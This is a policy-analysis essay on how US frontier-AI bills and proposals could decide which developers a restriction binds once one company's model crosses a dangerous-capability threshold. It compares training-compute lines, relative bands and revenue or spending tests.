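# Deciding which AI developers a restriction binds when one of them crosses a danger threshold

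## How one developer's finding could restrict the others

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them, because training one takes very large amounts of money and computing power. In 2026, members of Congress, researchers and the head of one of those companies proposed rules that would let the US government stop or slow frontier model development when a model turns out to be dangerous. The danger would normally come to light at one company first. A regulator would then have to decide whether to restrict only that company or its competitors too, and if so, which ones.

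The restriction takes effect when one developer's model is officially found to have a specified dangerous capability. This finding is the *trigger*, and the developers that must obey the restriction from then on are the *bound group*.

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of skill in some field above which a model counts as a hazard. For biology, the threshold could use wording from the *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, and cover models that give help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a biological weapon. The bill treats the risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. In cybersecurity, the threshold might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Scientific American reported that Anthropic declined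 to release a model called Mythos to the public because the company thought it was too good at finding such flaws.

A threshold for automated AI research is harder to define. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers one candidate, the point at which a model fully automates software engineering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that models could not yet build their successors without human help but might "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). The same story cites a finding by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

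Most regulation applies without a trigger. The July bill would require a large developer to publish a safety framework, pay for an outside audit every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whether or not anyone had found its models dangerous. Companies can anticipate such duties. A trigger-based rule has no effect until a model is found dangerous, then applies quickly, possibly to companies that had nothing to do with that model. The regulator must either decide beforehand which companies the rule will bind, or decide in a hurry after the finding, while knowing little about what rivals are running internally.

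The argument for restricting a developer's rivals too is that the companies are close together. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). When Anthropic held Mythos back, every other developer remained free to build and release a model with the same capability. A government order that stopped only the first company would have much the same weakness, because it might barely delay the capability's arrival elsewhere.

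### What the current proposals would restrict

None of the proposals below is law, and they differ a good deal in reach.

The emergency orders in section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act have the narrowest reach. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the company could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

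Each order must name one developer and the model or models it covers. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It covers fine-tuned or merged versions of a named model and, unless the order provides otherwise, any later model trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs. The clause on later models could affect competitors, because training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) is a common way to catch up. But an unrelated company that did this might not be among the persons bound, and it is unclear how a court would reconcile the clause on who is bound with the clause on which models are covered.

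An order against one developer would not bind a rival that reached the same capability independently. To stop that rival, the Secretary would need a separate order based on a determination about the rival's own model. The Secretary could serve several orders on the same day, but the bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and a company could plausibly argue that a model two months short of the threshold poses neither kind of risk. So under the July text, the Secretary could restrict a group of developers only by making a separate finding about each one.

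That text may not be the one that Congress takes up. The House referred the bill, which has sponsors from both parties, to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan, one of its two original lead sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on November 19 (Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision would still let the government block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

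Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring every developer of advanced models to get government approval before a release. A refusal would block only the model under review, and competitors' models would be judged on their own applications. The licensing office could still respond to one finding by raising its standards for later applicants. As Hashim and colleagues describe the system, approval is tied to release, so it would do little to restrict automated AI research, which a company can do with a model it never releases.

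The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further by having government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal as well as external deployment. The draft also contains an emergency power, which Jacobs described as "targeted" authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her description suggests orders against particular models, much like those in the FRONTIER Act.

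Its other, more unusual power would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This power covers companies as a class, and of the powers in the three bills it looks the easiest to apply to a whole group after one company's result. However, although the emergency orders would be available almost at once, most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, several times the usual gap between leading companies.

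In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing, meaning deliberately slower growth in capabilities. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety and security research.

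To pace AI development, Amodei would have a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety and security. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei prefers this to a cap on the computing used for research. Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, calls the agency's combined powers something close to a license to train.

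The framework covers only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's earlier post, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Who must wait therefore depends on what "near" means, and equally on what "significantly more capable" means. Suppose the leading company finishes a model on day 0 and a rival finishes an equally good one on day 60, under a 90-day wait. If the law compares each model with its own maker's previous one, both companies wait and the 60-day gap remains. If it compares each model with the best in the industry, the rival's model is not an advance and does not have to wait. The rival could then take the lead by using its model on day 60, a month before the leading company could use its own.

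AI Futures Project offers four options, and three of them treat frontier companies as a group:

- The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing on serving existing models to outside customers.
- A milder rule would fix minimum shares, for example 70% of computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
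- Alternatively, companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This works like Amodei's waiting period but lasts three to four and a half times as long.
- The most ambitious is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate for each company separately.

The group prefers the risk ceiling if a government can run it well, because it rewards a company for being safer and doesn't slow work that is already safe. But it concedes that risk assessments are more open to abuse. A slowdown based on computing power would apply to all frontier companies equally, so an official could not use it to punish a company the government dislikes. Even under the risk ceiling, a company's allowance depends on how many frontier companies there are. In the group's illustrative figures, the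 average allowance is 1% a month with three companies. With six companies and the same total risk, each would get about half a percent.

### Two ways to draw the group wrongly

The July FRONTIER Act includes a standard for a good definition in its passage on updating thresholds. The thresholds should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest.

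In a hypothetical case with three companies, Company A's model crosses a biology threshold and triggers the restriction. Company B has a similar model that is two months behind. Company C has used as much computing power as A, but to train a model for writing software, and it removed the relevant biology from the training data.

Leaving B out of the definition is the first error. The restriction then protects the public for about two months, until B, which is unrestricted, develops the same capability. B may also take A's customers in the meantime. If only the company that reports a dangerous result suffers for it, every company also has a reason to test less thoroughly.

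A definition that covers C results in the second error. C loses research time and perhaps revenue, and nobody is safer from biological weapons. This can also do political damage, since companies that can show they were harmless make effective opponents of the whole system.

Lowering a threshold to include more companies like B will usually include more like C as well, and raising it will usually exclude more of both. Where to set it depends on how much the restriction would harm a company bound by mistake. Stopping all of a company's training for months calls for better evidence that it belongs in the group than making it wait 14 days before it uses a new model for research. Which companies to bind also depends on the dangerous capability. If A's model had crossed a cyber threshold, C might have been the more urgent company to bind, because its model is for writing software.

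The July bill would also make it easier to release a developer covered by mistake than to add one wrongly left out. The official in charge could raise the coverage thresholds by regulation, which could eventually release a company like C, but could not lower them to bring in a company like B. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The emergency orders would not help if B fell below the computing line, because they apply only to developers above it.

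### Four kinds of test

A training-compute test binds every developer that has trained a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A company-size test binds developers whose revenue or AI spending exceeds a set amount, on the assumption that only rich companies can build the most capable models. Capability testing means running the same dangerous-capability tests on rivals' models and binding the developers whose models score close enough to the one that triggered the restriction. Designation is a regulator's formal decision that a named company or model falls under the rules.

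A law can combine several ways of deciding which developers it binds. The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer by training compute, with the threshold set at 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on companies with more revenue and AI spending. Its emergency orders depend on a decision about one named company.

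## Training compute as the test

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it depends mainly on two choices the developer has to make anyway. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token, the standard estimate is:

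training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula omits some smaller calculations, such as the extra ones that relate tokens to each other in very long texts, but it is close enough for most purposes.

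Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the 10^25 threshold in European law and well under half the 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, the formula needs the number of parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its first long training run therefore took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6×10^25, which is 18 times the correct figure and would wrongly put the model above the European line.

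An outsider who doesn't know a model's design can instead estimate its training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. If a company runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they will perform about 3×10^26 operations. A regulator could use this method to check a company's own figure against its chip purchases, cloud bills or electricity use.

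### Which operations count

After the first long run on general text, developers train a model further in several ways, and a law has to specify which of these count toward training compute. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also train on synthetic data, which another model or an earlier version of the same one generated.

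The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, counts computation for the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier model transparency, uses almost the same words. Neither list mentions synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act mentions it in a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts and officials read the law. The recital counts computation for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

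Whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts could decide whether a restriction binds a company. Suppose a hypothetical model used 7×10^25 FLOP for original training and 2.5×10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 9.5×10^25. The developer also used a model with 500 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, since there is no backward step, so the data took another 10^25 FLOP. Including it raises the total to 1.05×10^26, just over a 10^26 line. A company this close to the line would have good reason to classify as much work as it could as data preparation.

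Reinforcement learning has a similar complication. The model must generate its attempts (two operations per parameter per token) before it can learn from them (six more). If the developer discards most attempts, generation can account for most of the compute. A regulator should state that discarded attempts count, because otherwise two companies that ran the same training could report quite different totals.

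Deciding what compute to count is harder when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2×10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22. The July bill would arguably treat the result as a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But it defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the compute threshold, and the start-up itself used far less. The bill is probably better read as excluding the start-up, though it doesn't make this clear.

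Other rules set a separate test for modified models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning passed its own compute threshold and cost more than $10 million at market prices for cloud computing. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

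Another drafting problem is that the July bill counts the computing used for any "substantial modification" but defines that term as a significant change in how a developer *deploys* a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Those changes may involve no training. The official in charge would have 180 days to write criteria for the term and could use them to specify which computing belongs in the total.

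The bill's definition covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so a regulator applying a trigger-based rule would not have to wait for a run to finish. The definition also applies the compute threshold to each model separately, so a company that trained ten different models at 8×10^25 FLOP each would not be a frontier developer, even though it had used 8×10^26 FLOP in total.

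### The lines in current laws and proposals

The main laws and proposals use one of two numbers.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Compute line (FLOP) | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 | 10^25 | None, though a provider can contest its coverage |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above a revenue threshold |
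| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | Main duties apply above a revenue threshold |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill in committee | 10^26 | Heavier duties above revenue and spending thresholds |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal, June 2026 | 10^25 | No duties at all below revenue and spending thresholds |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, closely resembles the California and New York laws and probably uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its summary of the FRONTIER Act, describes the three as "closely related" statutes that the July version of the bill would partly override. The November revision may have changed the bill's definitions.

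Governments also differ in how easily they can move their compute lines. EU officials can raise or lower theirs (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The July FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the line but not lower it. The official would have to review the line at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". This is odd, because more efficient algorithms are the main reason a regulator might want to lower a compute line.

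In California, only the Legislature can change the compute threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The California Department of Technology does collect opinions on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* input form.

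SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. On November 18, a state report recommended that California also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the Legislature added those powers to SB 53 and kept its definitions, the threshold lawmakers chose for reporting requirements would also determine which companies the state could stop.

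### A fixed line and a relative band

Each line in the table is a *fixed line*, meaning an absolute number. The alternative is a *relative band*, which covers every developer whose run is at least some fraction of a reference run. The reference could be the largest run so far or the run that produced the triggering model.

Suppose five developers' largest runs are 3×10^27, 10^27, 4×10^26, 8×10^25 and 2×10^25 FLOP, and the first developer's model triggers the restriction. The table shows which developers each rule would bind. In the fifth column, the first developer has since trained a larger model, at 2×10^28 FLOP.

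| Largest run at the time of the trigger | Fixed line at 10^25 | Fixed line at 10^26 | One tenth of the largest run | One tenth of the largest run, after the leader trains at 2×10^28 | One tenth of the triggering run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^27 (the leader) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8×10^25 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
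| 2×10^25 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A fixed line at 10^25 binds all five developers, and one at 10^26 binds three. A band at one tenth of the largest run sets the cutoff at 3×10^26, which also binds three.

The leader's next run then raises that cutoff to 2×10^27 FLOP, which releases the second and third developers from the restriction. This could easily happen if the restriction were only a waiting period, because companies could keep training. It could also happen if the company with the largest run were outside the restriction. The two released developers' models would be just as capable as before. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP was close enough to a dangerous capability to justify restricting its developer, someone else's larger model does not make it safer.

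Tying the band to the triggering run avoids this. The cutoff stays at 3×10^26 however large later runs become, and a new developer that passes it joins the bound group. If a smaller developer causes the trigger, the cutoff is lower. Had the danger appeared in the 4×10^26 model, the cutoff would have been 4×10^25 and the restriction would also have bound the fourth developer. The lower cutoff makes sense because evidence that a smaller run can produce the capability is a reason to worry about more developers.

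The one-tenth fraction can be converted into the time a developer would need to catch up. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four to five times a year. Training methods have also become more efficient, by a factor of nearly three a year on one estimate (described below). A developer that keeps up with both trends increases its effective training compute by a factor of about 13 a year, so it would close a tenfold gap in roughly 11 months. A band at one hundredth would reach developers nearly two years behind. One tenth is therefore wider than necessary for a 90-day restriction but too narrow for a two-year one. This is only a rough guide, because a company with enough money can jump ahead of the trend with one very large training run.

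A practical disadvantage of a relative band is that a company may not know how much compute went into a rival's unreleased model, whereas it can check for itself whether it has passed 10^26. The regulator would need to collect those figures in advance and publish the resulting cutoff when the trigger occurs. Kumar and Manning describe a version that updates on a schedule, in which the rule covers, for three months at a time, any new model within a factor of ten of the largest one that existed when the period began. That gives developers a stable number to plan around, but it still releases companies when the leader moves ahead.

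### How many models will cross each line

A fixed training-compute threshold binds more developers over time. To estimate how quickly, Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above several such thresholds through 2028.

The forecast uses a database from the research group Epoch AI with training compute estimates for about 450 notable models, and is fitted to the 296 from 2017 to 2023. It first projects the world's total AI computing. One source implied growth of 3.4 times a year and the historical data implied 6.3, and the lower figure gets three times the weight, for a median of about 4.1. The forecast then assumes that training released models will take 40% of that computing in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

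Next they divided the training share among models of different sizes. Historically, the largest models have used most of the training compute; in 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it. The largest model's share of the year's total has varied widely, so they drew it from a range of 5% to 50%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and got these forecasts for the number of released models above each line at the end of the year (medians, with 90% intervals for 2028).

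| Fixed line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models above each fixed compute line also increases every year. In the median forecast, about 32 models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest model's compute stays almost level, at a median of 14 to 16 a year, although the 90% interval for 2028 is 7 to 35. Within a factor of about three, the median is 6 to 8 a year.

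When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, all the actual counts fell inside its 90% intervals. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the data they fitted included those years and some of the intervals were wide. For 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the actual count was 54.

The forecasts also count models rather than developers. One company may release several models a year, so 81 models above 10^26 might come from 20 companies or fewer. The forecasts leave out models that companies use only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones when a restriction is triggered. Even so, the trend matters for a law that stays in force for years, because a 10^26 compute threshold that captured a handful of leading models in 2025 will probably capture dozens by 2028, many of them well behind the leaders.

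Kumar and Manning note that the steady caseload from a relative band would suit a regulator, but they don't say that such a band is better. They say the choice depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier. When the trigger is a dangerous capability, the danger comes mostly from the absolute amount, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it is two years behind the leader.

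### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

The best-known case for compute is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues that compute is the most suitable single measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. More compute generally means more capability, and so more potential for harm. A regulator can also quantify compute, learn the figure early (even before training begins) and check it from outside.

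These advantages are larger after a trigger, when a regulator has little time. Testing every rival's unreleased model could take weeks, while a list of training runs could be ready the same day. A company also can't easily evade the test by training less, because it would usually end up with a worse model.

However, Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter. They would use it to decide which developers must notify the government and have their models tested, and then use the test results to help decide what precautions to require. They warn against using compute alone to choose those precautions. Their argument therefore supports requiring every developer above a compute threshold to submit to testing once a trigger occurs. It gives much less support to stopping all of those developers from training for months. A short pause during the tests falls somewhere in between, and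 seems defensible if it stays short.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds are likely to fail. She writes that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She also points to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did better than the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model released the year before.

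The reduction in this example is smaller when measured in compute instead of parameters. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the formula above, training took about 7×10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 4×10^24 FLOP for Falcon. Llama 3 8B had one twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about one fifth of its compute. Still, a fivefold reduction in less than a year would be a serious problem for any fixed compute threshold.

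Hooker's point about unpredictability applies most strongly to a number that legislators choose in advance, since a model doesn't change in any special way at exactly 10^26 operations. A band tied to the triggering run is better justified, because at least one model has had the dangerous capability at a known amount of compute. Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field changes, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

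#### Efficiency gains

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that efficiency gains halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023.

At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 27 months, which would put it within reach of developers training at that scale. At the ends of the interval, this tenfold drop would take 17 months or nearly four years. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate had risen to about four times a year, which would shorten the drop to 20 months.

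These averages may not apply equally to every developer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from the same period one at a time in small models. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, while the earlier estimate implied a gain of about 22,000 times over that period. Most of the remaining gain came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. A developer with modest computing power may therefore catch up more slowly than the eight-month figure suggests.

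These estimates are also based on how well models predict text, while a regulator needs to know whether a model can help with a biological weapon or find software flaws. The compute needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall much faster or more slowly than the average. The data also end in 2023, before AI was doing much of the research itself.

A rule could account for efficiency gains by lowering the cutoff on a schedule. If a trigger set the cutoff at 3×10^26, the rule could halve it every eight months while the restriction lasted. After two years the cutoff would be just under 4×10^25, low enough to cover the developer in the example whose largest run was 8×10^25. The July FRONTIER Act would not allow such a schedule.

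A compute test can also miss specialized models. Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion units of genetic code, so training it took about 2×10^24 FLOP. That is one fiftieth of the American line, but some models of this kind might be a concern if the trigger were a biological danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this by setting a reporting line of 10^26 for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A trigger-based law could likewise set a lower line for specialized models in the field where the danger appeared.

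#### Reasoning at run time

Training compute has also become a less complete measure because models now do more computation after training, when people use them. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A user can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result.

The amount of compute a model uses to answer a question can vary widely. A model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4×10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 4×10^14. If the same model makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses a thousand times as much compute and may solve a problem that it would otherwise fail, even though its training compute is the same.

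Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI found in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) that several techniques let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times more compute on each answer. In the five-developer example, this could let the model trained at 8×10^25 perform like one trained at 8×10^26. It would then outperform the third developer's model, whose developer a 10^26 line does bind.

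How much this matters depends on the danger. Someone seeking help with a weapon might have to pay for all the extra computing, and a company that hosts the model can limit how much it sells. But a developer automating AI research can run the model on its own chips for as long as it likes. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the November revision of the FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. For that risk, a company's total computing may be a better guide than the size of its largest training run. Kumar and Manning assumed that 60% to 70% of AI computing goes to things other than training released models, including research experiments and running the models, and a training-compute test counts almost none of it.

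Developers often feed the results of run-time reasoning back into training, as synthetic data or through reinforcement learning. The compute used for that reasoning then contributes to a new model's abilities, so a rule that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data will capture part of the run-time compute that the measure would otherwise miss.

### The dispute over 10^25

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 became a political argument in October 2026. On October 17, David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, wrote on X that an "Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He objected mainly to the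 10^25 line.

Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Amodei called for federal legislation. He argued that the rules would help established companies because rich laboratories can afford the fixed costs more easily than small firms and independent developers. Leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

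He has a good case on compute alone. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. A run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion. The median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 also supports his word "eventually".

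But the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer that meets its compute test only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would normally meet neither condition. If the bill in Congress keeps those conditions, it would leave out most of the small firms Sacks is worried about, at least until they become large. His objection is much stronger if the bill drops the conditions.

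The other reply is that a low compute threshold allows for gains in efficiency. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, and proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will fall below a 10^26 threshold in a little over two years and reach 10^25 in about four and a half.

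These replies work better for some duties than for others. Anthropic's proposal is mainly about testing, publishing results and reporting incidents, and it makes sense to impose those duties early and to include companies that may become important later. A restriction that follows a trigger would burden a company far more. In the five-developer example, a 10^25 line would bind a company whose largest run used 150 times less compute than the one that revealed the danger. On past trends that company would need nearly two years to catch up, so a 90-day stop would do it real harm for very little benefit.

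Reporting and restriction could have different compute thresholds. Developers above 10^25 FLOP could report the size of their training runs to the government, which would be a small burden, and a trigger would restrict only those with runs within a factor of ten of the triggering run. The regulator could use the reports to identify those developers when a trigger occurs.

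## Company revenue and spending as the test

Anthropic's conditions on revenue and spending measure the whole company, whereas a compute threshold measures a single model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes the fullest case for measuring the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI rules should cover a developer once its total yearly spending on AI research, or on computing for AI, passes a set amount. The rules would then apply to how the company trains, tests, secures and uses all of its models.

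The sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an example, and a legislature could pick another amount, count only spending on computing, or add a compute threshold.

### Why regulate the company

Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is that training compute is hard to count, and they add some problems to those described above. When a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If models start learning continuously while customers use them, all the computing that serves those customers might count as training compute. States could also answer such questions differently, so the law might cover a model in one state but not in another. Measuring total spending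 avoids most of these problems, because the money counts regardless of which run it paid for.

They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might own two models that could be dangerous together, a very capable one without knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker one with that knowledge.

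Ball and Ramakrishnan's main comparison is with banks, which they think AI developers resemble more than drug makers. US law regulates drugs one product at a time, and a drug normally stays the same after it leaves the factory. The law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only five to ten US companies work at the frontier, that legislators can keep track of those companies more easily than of their models, and that a high spending threshold exempts start-ups.

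Finally, they warn against using dangerous capabilities to decide which companies the rules cover. If the rules apply to a company only when someone finds its model dangerous, the company has a reason not to check for dangerous capabilities.

### Applying the argument after a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal mainly for gathering information, at a stage when nobody knows which dangers are real. After a trigger, a regulator knows of a specific danger in a specific model and needs to find out which other developers are close to the same danger. A developer's budget is weak evidence of how close it is. In the earlier three-company example, a spending test would probably bind Company C, whose coding model is harmless, because it used as much computing as Company A.

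The argument is much stronger when the danger is automated AI research. Total computing then matters more than the largest training run, and total spending is a reasonable measure of computing. A company's unpublished methods and internal use of models also affect how fast it can improve its models, and these belong to the company as a whole.

Company-wide rules also make it easier to define what a bound developer must stop doing. The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act apply to named models, so the bill needs extra clauses to cover fine-tuned, merged and derived versions. An order barring a company from training or running any model with the dangerous capability would not depend on where one model ends and the next begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about disclosure duties, and it applies at least as well to stop orders.

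A law can therefore select companies by their models and then restrict the companies' activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a version that would impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they call it a sensible intermediate step. In a footnote, they allow that a clearly dangerous capability might also bring a developer under the rules, if legislators draft the test cautiously.

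### The formulas

California's SB 53 sets its size threshold at $500 million in annual gross revenue, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation. New York's original RAISE Act used a spending test, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate replaced this test with California's revenue threshold.

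| Rule | Revenue | Spending | Which must be met |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, "large" developers | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | None | Revenue |
| Original RAISE Act | None | Over $5 million on one model and over $100 million in total | Both spending amounts |
| July FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Both |
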